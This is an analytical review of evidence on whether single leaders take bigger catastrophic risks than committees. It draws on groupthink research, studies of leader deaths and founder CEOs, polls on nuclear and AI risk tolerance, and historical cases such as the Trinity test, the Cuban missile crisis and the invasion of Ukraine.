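Groups can also improve judgement by sharing information. The Good Judgment Project, a large tournament in which volunteers forecast world events, assigned some people to work alone and others to teams. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the teams made more accurate forecasts. The forecasters got regular scores and had no leader to please, which may be why they did better than many real committees would.

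Advisers seem to influence decisions in government too, even when a president has the final say. In records of 2,685 American foreign policy deliberations between 1947 and 1988, presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawkish advisers dominated the discussion, even after accounting for how hawkish the president was. A ruler who chooses loyalists with the same instincts could therefore make conflict more likely.

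### Groupthink and its critics

Irving Janis (1972), a psychologist at Yale, argued in *Victims of Groupthink* that close-knit groups can make bad decisions because members care more about agreeing than about weighing the alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects. His main example was the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which President John F. Kennedy's advisers approved despite serious weaknesses in the plan. Janis thought much the same group avoided the problem in the Cuban missile crisis the following year.

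If Janis was right, a leader can have excellent advisers and still get poor advice. But Janis already knew which decisions had turned out badly, so he could have looked for signs of conformity in those cases and overlooked them in successful ones. *Groupthink Reconsidered* (Whyte, 1989) offers another explanation. A group that sees every option as a loss may prefer a gamble to a certain loss, and discussion then strengthens that preference. On this view, the members might agree on a bad idea without anyone suppressing a doubt.

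Later tests supported some parts of the theory better than others. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, Matie Flowers (1977) had some leaders announce their preferred solution at the start and others encourage discussion first. Groups with the more directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but whether members already knew one another made little difference. Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992) compared historical cases in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* and also found that poor procedures mattered more than cohesion.

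The problem may therefore come more from leaders who make disagreement pointless or dangerous than from friendship between advisers. A president can do this by speaking first, or a dictator by imprisoning people. Asking advisers for their views in private before the leader speaks is a simple precaution, but they would need to trust that the leader would not punish them for their answers.

### When leaders die in office

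Leaders' influence is hard to measure because they usually leave office for reasons connected with how their country is doing. A recession may bring down a president, for example, and growth may then recover whoever takes over. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided much of this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of these deaths was presumably unrelated to the economy. They tested whether growth changed between the years before and after each death by more than the country's usual ups and downs would explain.

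They found unusually large changes in economic growth after the deaths of autocrats, but no clear change after the deaths of democratic leaders. They estimate that replacing a leader with one who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Some autocrats were holding their countries back and others were helping them, so the finding concerns how much the individual matters rather than whether autocrats are worse on average.

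This is better evidence than the wide spread of growth rates among autocracies, but it rests on only 57 deaths, and fewer within each type of government. It also compares autocracies with democracies, not personalist regimes with institutionalised ones. An autocrat's death may also set off a struggle within the regime that affects growth even if the successor is no better or worse.

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compared successful assassinations of leaders with failed attempts. Whether a bullet hits a leader is largely a matter of luck. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt, with no comparable effect for democratic leaders. Successful assassinations also tended to intensify small conflicts already under way. One person's survival can therefore affect both war and the rules that constrain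 later leaders, but this does not make killing a dictator a reliable way to bring peace.

### Powerful chief executives and founders

Companies provide many more leaders to compare. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira's *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005) studied 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. It treated chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only executive on the board, or were also chairman and president. Share returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives, which included some of the best and worst performers. This fits Sah and Stiglitz's prediction that centralised organisations have more variable results.

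The cause is uncertain. Founders often run young companies in fast-changing industries, where results would vary a lot under anyone. Adams and colleagues tried to account for such differences but could not assign founders to companies at random. Cheng (2008) found a related pattern in *Board Size and the Variability of Corporate Performance*. Results varied less at companies with larger boards, but volatile companies may choose small boards because they need to decide quickly.

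Results can be more variable without being worse on average. In *Understanding the Relationship Between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance* (2009), the same three economists estimated that founder-CEOs improve company performance on average. Removing founders to reduce risk could therefore cost shareholders money and deprive customers of products they want.

Founders seem to be unusually confident. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a survey of 2,994 new business owners. About 81 percent thought their own business had at least a 70 percent chance of succeeding, and a third thought success was certain. Only 39 percent gave other businesses like theirs odds that good. Some of the owners may have had special advantages, but it is unlikely that so many did.

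The pattern also appears among founders who have already succeeded. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident Than Professional CEOs?*, compared founders with other chief executives of large American companies. The founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in calls with investors, and were more likely to issue earnings forecasts that proved too high. They also held on to valuable share options for longer, as if they thought the shares were too cheap. The forecasts are the strongest evidence, because outsiders can compare them with actual earnings. A founder might keep options out of loyalty or a taste for risk, and might use cheerful language to promote the company.

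Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that companies with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation and obtained more patents, but had more volatile share returns. Investors can manage this risk by owning shares in many companies, since one great success may pay for several failures, but people have no similar way to spread the risk of a global catastrophe.

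### Why a wider spread matters

A small increase in spread can greatly increase the chance of an extreme result. Suppose results are normally distributed with the same average under single leaders and committees, but the spread is 25 percent wider under single leaders. The table shows the chance that a result falls below a catastrophe line, whose distance from the average is measured in standard deviations of the committees' results.

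| How far the line is below average | Chance under a committee | Chance under a single leader | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 5.5% | 2.4 times |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.82% | 6 times |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 0.07% | 22 times |

Single leaders would also produce more triumphs, by the same factors. That may be a fair trade-off for most companies and economic policies, but it is a bad one if the worst result is extinction, because no later triumph could make up for it.

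The argument reverses if catastrophe is the normal outcome. If the average result lies one standard deviation below the line for catastrophe, a committee would end in catastrophe 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a single leader. Someone who thinks a country or company is already heading for disaster can therefore reasonably prefer a bold leader. But a confident leader may exaggerate the coming disaster as easily as the benefits of their own plan.

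Nobody knows whether the risk of catastrophe follows a normal distribution, so the ratios are only an illustration. A founder whose company has a volatile share price might be very careful about safety, and a manager who is cautious in ordinary business could neglect a danger that has never arisen.

### Students, companies and growth rates as stand-ins

Friedman's results suggest that officials and the public judge uncertainty about equally badly, so it is reasonable to study that bias in students and other ordinary people instead of leaders. It is harder to know what people would do if millions of lives depended on them. Fear might make them think more carefully, but McDermott expects time pressure to make them rely more on instinct, and a real crisis would involve both fear and time pressure.

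The evidence from companies applies most directly to founders who run AI companies, since they operate under similar laws and have similar investors. But it mostly measures gains and losses to shareholders. A founder could protect the share price for years while exposing outsiders to a danger that investors ignored, especially if the company would not have to pay for the harm.

Growth rates show that individual autocrats can make a large difference over several years, through many decisions that other people carry out, whereas a nuclear launch could depend on one judgement made in a few minutes. Leaders can also sometimes notice and correct mistakes in economic policy, but a leader who gambles with a rare catastrophe may see only good results. If each gamble has an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, 59 percent of leaders who take five will avoid disaster every time, and they can then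 cite that record to anyone who urges caution before a sixth.

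## Surveys of how much risk leaders and the public accept

Opponents of one-person control often assume that the public would accept less risk than the leader who decides for it. If that is wrong, giving more people a say could leave everyone in as much danger as before. Surveys can test the assumption, but only if they measure how much risk people would accept rather than how likely they think a disaster is. Most polls measure beliefs or policy preferences, so it is hard to tell from them how much risk people would accept.

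### Discomfort with sole authority

In a 2023 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons (El Baz, *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority*). This figure measures attitudes to the procedure, not how likely people thought a nuclear war was or how much risk of one they would tolerate.

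The answers varied by party. With Joe Biden, a Democrat, as president, 73 percent of Republicans were uncomfortable, compared with 65 percent of independents and 48 percent of Democrats. El Baz suggests that Republicans might feel more comfortable, and Democrats less so, under a Republican president. Later polls fit this prediction, though they asked a different question. AP's *What Americans think about Trump's judgment on military force* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about three in ten Americans had a high level of trust in President Trump's judgement on using nuclear weapons, and more than half had little or none. On this and similar questions, about six in ten Republicans had high trust in him and roughly nine in ten Democrats had low trust. Many people therefore seem to object to the person who holds the power as well as to the rule, which will also apply to future presidents.

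Few Americans want to take the president out of nuclear policy altogether. In the 2023 poll, 71 percent thought the president should have at least a fair amount of influence over it, while 77 percent wanted the same for military leaders, about 70 percent for Congress and 62 percent for the American people. Influence over policy is much vaguer than a veto over a launch, though. Congress is the obvious alternative to the president, but 63 percent of respondents distrusted it as a source of information on nuclear issues (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023).

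### Approval of a nuclear strike

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave Americans a choice like the one President Harry Truman faced in 1945. Participants read an invented news story in which the United States imposed severe sanctions on Iran for violating a nuclear agreement. Iran then attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the same death toll as at Pearl Harbor (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons*). Congress declared war. The president could either send troops to march on Tehran, with about 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war.

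Sagan and Valentino's later article *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* found that 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians to continuing the invasion. In another group, 67 percent preferred a conventional attack with the same death toll to the invasion. The 11-point gap suggests that some people objected to nuclear weapons in particular, but that most did not find this objection decisive. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that 60 percent approved of the strike in a version where it would kill two million civilians. Because a person can approve of a president's choice without preferring it, this figure does not show that a higher death toll made the strike more popular.

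According to Truthout, the polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 620 people in July 2015, and 40 percent still chose the bomb when the story offered a diplomatic way out. If the 620 were spread evenly over these four versions, each group had about 155 people and a margin of error of about 8 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that support was widespread, but weak evidence that it was above half.

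Someone who dislikes sole authority as a general rule can consistently approve of this particular strike, which comes after an enemy has killed thousands of Americans. Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president who is considering using nuclear weapons during a war.

A national vote would probably approve the strike, because majority voting amplifies a group's existing leaning. If five people were drawn at random from the group in which 56 percent preferred the strike, and each decided independently, a majority would choose it 61 percent of the time, but all five would choose it only 5.5 percent of the time.

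### How far the nuclear results depend on the question

Americans give more cautious answers to general questions. Westberg's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* describes a 2010 Chicago Council survey in which 57 percent said the United States should use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack and another 20 percent said it should never use them, so 77 percent opposed first use. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that 35 percent thought the 1945 bombings were justified, 31 percent thought they were not, and a third were unsure. Sagan and Valentino argue that it is easy to answer such questions cautiously because they do not mention the soldiers who might die if the bomb is not used.

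But their story makes caution hard to choose, because its main versions offer only an invasion or a massacre. The real conflict between the United States and Iran in 2026 began differently. YouGov (2026) found in April that 34 percent of Americans supported the war and 53 percent opposed it. AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran have gone too far* found that 62 percent opposed sending ground troops. Most of the public might therefore have opposed starting the invasion that the bomb was supposed to end.

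According to the War Prevention Initiative's summary, *Still Taboo?* (Koch and Wells, 2021) found that Americans became less supportive of a nuclear strike when they read vivid information about its consequences or when the enemy might retaliate with nuclear weapons. They were more supportive when the decision was the president's than when it was their own, which suggests that some people will endorse a leader's strike that they would not order themselves. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Use* (Bowen, Goldfien and Graham), which reports further experiments, notes that earlier studies varied either the advantages or the disadvantages of a strike and got a wide range of results. No single percentage can therefore represent the public's view of nuclear use.

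Iran has no nuclear weapons in Sagan and Valentino's scenario, so respondents were deciding whether to kill foreigners to save Americans without risking nuclear retaliation. Their answers show a willingness to impose deaths on other people, but not how much risk of nuclear war Americans would accept for themselves. Koch and Wells's result on retaliation suggests that they would be less willing to accept that risk than to impose deaths on others.

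### Elites and citizens in the same experiments

The best way to find out whether leaders and citizens disagree about risk is to ask both the same questions. Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that did this with political elites and ordinary citizens. Each experiment changed one feature of a situation, such as the cost of a war, and Kertzer compared how much this changed the answers of each group. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, report that the two groups differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 11.7 percent, after a correction for the number of tests.

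Kertzer also found that elites and citizens had similar foreign policy attitudes once he accounted for their demographics. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gaps between the two groups, and that many of these gaps come from demographic differences rather than expertise, according to the abstract quoted in *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020).

This seriously challenges the idea that people in power think about risk differently from other people. But a study can miss a real difference, particularly when few elites take part, because the result may not be statistically significant. Two groups can also react equally strongly to new information even if they started with different levels of risk tolerance.

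Accounting for demographics can also hide a difference that puts the public at risk. Sagan and Valentino found that older Americans were more willing to support a nuclear strike. If leaders are mostly old, they may be more willing to use nuclear weapons than the people they govern, even if they are no different from other people their age.

Even if elites matched citizens on average, a single leader could still be far from that average. These studies also did not sample personalist rulers, whose route to power may favor people who like taking risks. Kertzer's results are therefore better evidence about the officials who might sit on a committee than about a dictator or a founder.

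### What AI leaders believe about catastrophe

Several prominent people in AI have given high estimates of the chance that it will go disastrously wrong, a figure often called p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected some of them:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent in 2025.
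- Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction.
- Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction within the next decade was over 10 percent.

All four estimates are beliefs about risk, and they cover different events. Things could go really badly without humans going extinct, and Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years. Only Amodei and Musk run AI companies. *The Economics of p(doom)* also lists Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, among the leaders whose estimates are about 10 to 25 percent. It links the AI researcher Yann LeCun with an estimate below 0.01 percent. As of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average estimate of 5 percent for human extinction or near-extinction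 by 2100, including about 3 percentage points from AI.

A chief executive who gives a 25 percent chance of disaster and keeps building may still find that risk unacceptable, if other companies would build the technology anyway. Suppose a founder thinks the chance is 25 percent if the company continues and 27 percent if it stops and leaves the lead to a more careless rival. By those estimates, continuing makes everyone safer, but the founder might strongly prefer that all the companies stop. By October 2026 leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

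We have good reason to be sceptical of a founder who makes this argument, because it depends on an estimate of the rival's carelessness that nobody can check and that flatters the founder. Still, we cannot tell from the public statement alone whether the founder has a high tolerance for risk or a low opinion of the competition. We also cannot tell from LeCun's low estimate how much risk he would accept.

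The numbers may also be less precise than they appear. Axios reports that a 10 percent estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the company hear it as they would hear an engineer say that a plane has a 10 percent chance of crashing.

### What risk the public would accept from AI

The most direct evidence of how much risk the public accepts is a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, which Noetel (2026) describes in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) and the Lowy Institute report polls of Australians' beliefs. Two recent American polls are about the pace of AI development. AP and the research centre NORC ran one, reported in the Los Angeles Times, and Reuters and the polling company Ipsos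 ran the other, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Source and date of survey | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan, October 2025 | 25% think AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years | Belief about risk |
| Lowy Institute, 2026 | 64% think AI's risks outweigh its benefits | Belief about risks and benefits |
| Noetel, 2025 | Half would refuse even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Willingness to bear risk |
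| Noetel, 2025 | 80% would support a 10-year delay to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | Willingness to wait for lower risk |
| The Straits Times, September 2026 | 55% think slowing AI development would be good, 13% bad | Policy preference |
| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | 64% think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Opinion about pace |

Refusing a 1 percent risk in exchange for such large benefits is very cautious. For someone who expects to live another 40 years and cares only about the length of their own life, a gamble between living 60 more years and dying immediately is worth taking if the risk of death is below 33 percent (1 − 40/60). Half of the respondents would have refused a risk one thirtieth as large. They may care about everybody else who would die, or they may not have believed in the promised benefits. Some may object to any catastrophic risk,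 and would also have refused a risk of 0.1 percent.

If the other half would accept the 1 percent risk, a randomly chosen Australian put in charge would impose it on everyone half the time. A group whose members judged independently and all had to agree would do so far less often. Disagreement among citizens is therefore a reason to worry about one-person control, even if leaders are no more reckless than anyone else.

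Noetel also reports that 94 percent of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and compares this with expert forecasts of a 2 to 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. His headline figure, that AI is 4,000 times too dangerous, is less convincing than the answers about trade-offs, because people have little reason to reject airline-level safety when nobody mentions what they would have to give up for it. He also compares a forecast of a rare disaster with a count of actual deaths, about 150 a year in commercial aviation.

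### What a wish to slow down means

Support for slowing AI is weaker evidence of a low tolerance for catastrophe, because people may support it for other reasons. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested different messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A truck driver who wants slower AI development to protect their job might still accept a small risk of extinction in return for keeping it.

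Competition with China makes the public's views harder to interpret. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent to stay ahead of the rest of the world. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews in the same week, found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The two results are compatible because Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between safety and staying ahead. A president who saw only one of them could misjudge what the public would accept.

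The answers a survey offers can have a similar effect. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), part of a campaign for safer AI, Australians most often chose a balanced approach to regulation. When they had to choose between minimal and strict rules, 69 percent chose strict ones.

Noetel's question about delay left out rivals. Respondents could choose to wait ten years, which was certain to cut the risk by nine tenths. A head of government usually cannot get that guarantee, because another country may carry on. Some of the apparent gap between cautious citizens and less cautious leaders may therefore come from the different choices they face. Asking AI executives Noetel's questions, and asking the public to choose between continuing and letting a rival lead, would help show how much of the gap those different choices explain.

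### People the surveys leave out

A survey of Americans cannot show that people in other countries have agreed to the risks of an American decision. In Sagan and Valentino's experiment, Americans weighed the lives of two million Iranian civilians against those of 20,000 American soldiers, and no Iranians took part. A large majority of those who favoured the strike thought the Iranian people were partly responsible for Iran's attack because they had not overthrown their government. By that reasoning, people who live under a dictator can be partly to blame for decisions that put them at risk.

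Australians are in a similar position with AI, because American companies build many of the leading systems and Australians cannot vote in American elections. Their answers to Noetel's survey may influence their own government, but they cannot veto the release of an AI system in California.

Future generations cannot answer surveys, and people alive today may want to move faster than their descendants would wish, because only people alive today can benefit from a cure that arrives this decade. Some evidence suggests that people do not think only of themselves. A majority of Noetel's respondents supported even a 50-year delay to reduce catastrophic risk, although many of the older ones would die before it ended.

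## Case records of decisions by single leaders

Leaders who make dangerous decisions rarely put a number on the risk they would accept. A possible exception is Arthur Compton, a Nobel-winning physicist who directed the Chicago part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to a 1959 magazine article, he would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of destroying all life on Earth had been above three in a million.

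### Trinity, 1945

The test, called Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The worry about it began in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues in Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later headed the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed and travelled to tell his superior, Compton, according to an interview with Hans Bethe in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). Bethe, who later led the laboratory's theoretical work, did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

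Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later made a fuller calculation. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy that electrons would radiate away, and chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. The losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan printed, says the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains at the narrowest point, but that this happened only at temperatures no planned weapon could reach. Physicists repeated the work in 1951 and in the 1970s and reached the same conclusion. But the public version of the original report dates from 1946, so nobody can be sure how closely it follows the reasoning before the test. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also admitted a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way.

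That report gives no probability, which is one reason to doubt the figure of three in a million. The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who said she had interviewed Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of the quotations in her article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought she had misunderstood Compton. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, says that no calculation could have produced the number, but that Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because Compton died only about three years after the article appeared. According to Bethe, whose account reached Kent through a colleague,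 Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and it was far too high.

If Compton did hold that view, the risk he would accept was low by wartime standards but high for public safety. A three-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent calculates that a policy as strict as the usual rules on radiation would tolerate a yearly extinction risk of no more than about one in a quadrillion (10^15), even if it gave no weight to future generations.

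In Buck's account, Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, and the project went ahead partly because German physicists might build a bomb first. But Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test. Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers, told The Real News Network that British intelligence had concluded by late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme. Ellsberg said that Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning this, and that officials had threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. Most of the people who might have reconsidered the risk therefore did not know that the reason for accepting it had disappeared.

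Ellsberg also thinks real concern lasted until the test. He says Enrico Fermi, the project's leading experimental physicist, put the chance that the theorists had missed some effect at about 10 percent. The better-documented story is that Fermi offered bets shortly before the explosion on whether it would destroy the world or only New Mexico. Most accounts treat this as a joke. Bethe may later have exaggerated his certainty that such a disaster was impossible. According to Time, he told a Senate committee soon after the war that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By the 1970s he was calling it "simply impossible", in a letter quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the question and played down how much work it had taken to answer.

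The physicists appear to have been right, so Trinity probably exposed the world to no real danger of this kind. But the procedure was poor. Bethe said that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's, so the man supposed to have set the threshold lacked the evidence to apply it. There is no known record of anyone putting the question to President Roosevelt, President Truman or Congress, any of whom could have stopped the test. Kent objects to leaving such decisions to the personal risk criteria of whichever scientists the people in charge choose to consult. He wants society to agree on an acceptable risk beforehand and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

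The test also posed a smaller but more certain risk to people living nearby, whom nobody consulted either. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, insisted on holding it on 16 July because Truman was about to begin negotiations with Stalin at Potsdam. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes how a storm then made the planned time of 4 a.m. unsafe. Waiting for the storm to pass would be much safer, but more residents would be awake and might see a secret operation. Groves agreed to delay the test by about an hour and a half but kept the date.

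Adolf Hitler also heard in 1942 that a bomb might turn the Earth into a glowing star, and his armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that he was "plainly not delighted" by the idea. Ellsberg counts this among Hitler's reasons for not pursuing a bomb. Nautilus gives a more ordinary reason, that German scientists doubted they could finish one before the war ended. Speer wrote his memoir decades later and had a reputation to repair, so it is weak evidence that Hitler was more careful than the Americans.

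### Cuba, 1962

In the spring of 1962 Nikita Khrushchev decided to secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The idea was his, but the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed it in May and formally approved it by a unanimous vote, subject to Fidel Castro's agreement. Historians still argue whether Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Castro's government from an American invasion, make up for the Soviet Union's shortage of long-range missiles, or gain leverage over Berlin.

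Anastas Mikoyan, one of the Presidium's most senior members, objected to Khrushchev's plan to put missiles in Cuba. He said that Castro would refuse them and that the Americans would discover them, but he went along with the decision. Castro accepted the missiles, and the Americans did discover them. The Presidium could stop Khrushchev, as it showed when it dismissed him in 1964. But its unanimous vote in 1962 gave little more protection than a decision by one person, because the other members were mostly following his lead.

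By October the Soviet Union had more than 40,000 troops in Cuba, along with medium-range missiles and around a hundred smaller nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. American intelligence greatly underestimated the number of troops and did not know that the warheads for the smaller weapons were on the island. President Kennedy's military advisers recommended air strikes and an invasion without knowing this.

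The Presidium was more useful once the crisis began. On the night of 22 October, as Kennedy prepared to announce a naval blockade, its members discussed what the Soviet commander in Cuba would be allowed to do if the Americans landed. An early draft of his orders would have let him use the smaller nuclear weapons, but the order Moscow sent excluded them. Three days later the Presidium approved Khrushchev's proposal to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade. The surviving notes of these meetings are brief, so it is hard to tell how much the others restrained Khrushchev and how much he had already changed his mind.

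Castro had less to lose by fighting on, because he expected an invasion within days. In a letter dated 26 October, he told Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded Cuba to occupy it, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and that this would be the moment to eliminate the danger forever. Khrushchev took this as a proposal for a nuclear first strike and replied that it would have started a world war. Castro answered that he had meant a response to an invasion already under way, not a surprise attack in peacetime. Under either interpretation, he was urging a use of nuclear weapons that would probably have destroyed Cuba and much of the world.

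Castro had almost complete power over Cuban policy but none over the Soviet warheads in Cuba, so Moscow decided whether they stayed. It had considered leaving the smaller weapons there after withdrawing the missiles. Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev sent to Havana in November, came to think this too dangerous and told Castro that Soviet law forbade it, though no such law existed. The Soviets removed the weapons soon afterwards.

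In Washington, Kennedy consulted about a dozen advisers and secretly recorded many of the meetings, so his side of the crisis is unusually well documented. On the first day, 16 October, most of the group, including Kennedy, leaned towards an air strike. He later said that if they had been forced to act within 24 hours, they would probably not have chosen as prudently. The days of secret discussion kept their options open, and the group used them to move towards a blockade, which the United States could lift or tighten later.

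By 27 October Kennedy was more cautious than most of his advisers. Khrushchev was now demanding that the United States remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey, and most of the advisers opposed an open trade because it would offend allies. Kennedy repeatedly argued that many people would think the trade fair, and that he could hardly go to war over missiles he had already wanted to replace. That evening he had his brother Robert tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the missiles would be removed. Only a few of the advisers knew. Earlier the same day, a Soviet officer in Cuba, acting without permission from Moscow, had ordered his men to shoot down an American spy plane, and the pilot died. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed days before to answer such an attack with an air strike, but he did not order one.

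A majority vote that day might well have produced a more dangerous policy. But Kennedy's power does not fully explain the restraint, since someone with the same power and the instincts of his generals would have attacked. His aide Theodore Sorensen reported that Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. If Kennedy meant this seriously, he knowingly accepted an enormous risk when he imposed the blockade, although he may have thought the other choices were worse. Sorensen's account does not specify whether Kennedy meant nuclear war or any fighting between the United States and the Soviet Union.

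The most famous example of one person preventing a launch also comes from 27 October. American destroyers were dropping small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, and its crew, exhausted by heat and bad air, did not know whether war had begun. B-59 carried one nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would sink the Americans and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. In the popular version, the captain, the political officer and the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, all had to agree to fire it, and only Arkhipov refused.

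Parts of that version are doubtful. Orlov described Savitsky calming down after talking with both other officers, not a formal vote. Other submariners doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. In Arkhipov's account, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it, and a captain who believed he was under attack might have dived and fired back. The rules are also unclear. Written instructions apparently required permission from Moscow, but some captains remembered officers telling them they could use the torpedo if attacked. The incident is fairly good evidence that a second senior officer can calm a frightened captain, but much weaker evidence that a three-person consent rule saved the world, because that rule may not have existed.

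Khrushchev announced on 28 October 1962 that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. When his colleagues removed him two years later, one of them had prepared an indictment accusing him of bringing the country to the edge of a major war over Cuba. Their complaints about agriculture, constant reorganisation and his habit of making decisions without them mattered at least as much. The prospect of losing office may have discouraged his successors from similar gambles, but his removal came too late to reduce the danger during the crisis.

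### The invasion of Ukraine, 2022

Historians have no recordings or committee notes of Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine, and they may never have any. They must rely on public events, leaked accounts and the claims of foreign intelligence services, all of which come from people with reasons to shape the story.

On 21 February 2022, three days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian television showed Putin asking members of his Security Council one by one whether they supported recognising two breakaway regions of the country. When his foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, answered hesitantly, Putin pressed him in front of the cameras to speak plainly. The next day the upper house of parliament unanimously authorised the use of troops abroad. Several bodies therefore had a formal say, but according to later press reports, only a handful of military and security officials knew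 about the full plan, and even the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, learned of it just hours beforehand.

Nobody has shown that a wider discussion would have stopped Putin. Many senior Russians shared his view that Ukraine belonged in Russia's sphere of influence, and the experiments on hawkish groups give no reason to think talking would have changed their minds. But the plan was kept secret from officials who knew about sanctions, logistics or Ukrainian public opinion, so they could neither contribute what they knew nor try to block it. The expectation of a quick victory suggests that their knowledge was badly needed.

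The nuclear danger seems to have been highest that autumn, when Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region and threatened Russian troops around Kherson. In September, Putin said that he would use all available means to defend Russian territory and that this was not a bluff. He then announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions that his army only partly controlled. In October, his defence minister told Western counterparts that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb". They rejected the charge and feared it might be a pretext.

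American officials took the threat seriously. The journalist Bob Woodward reported in 2024 that intelligence agencies had put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50 percent if Ukraine surrounded the forces in Kherson. If the chance of Ukraine surrounding them was 20 percent, for example, this estimate implied a 10 percent chance of nuclear use by that route. Russia withdrew from the city in November with its army largely intact, so the condition never arose. The United States said publicly that it saw no sign of Russia preparing to use nuclear weapons.

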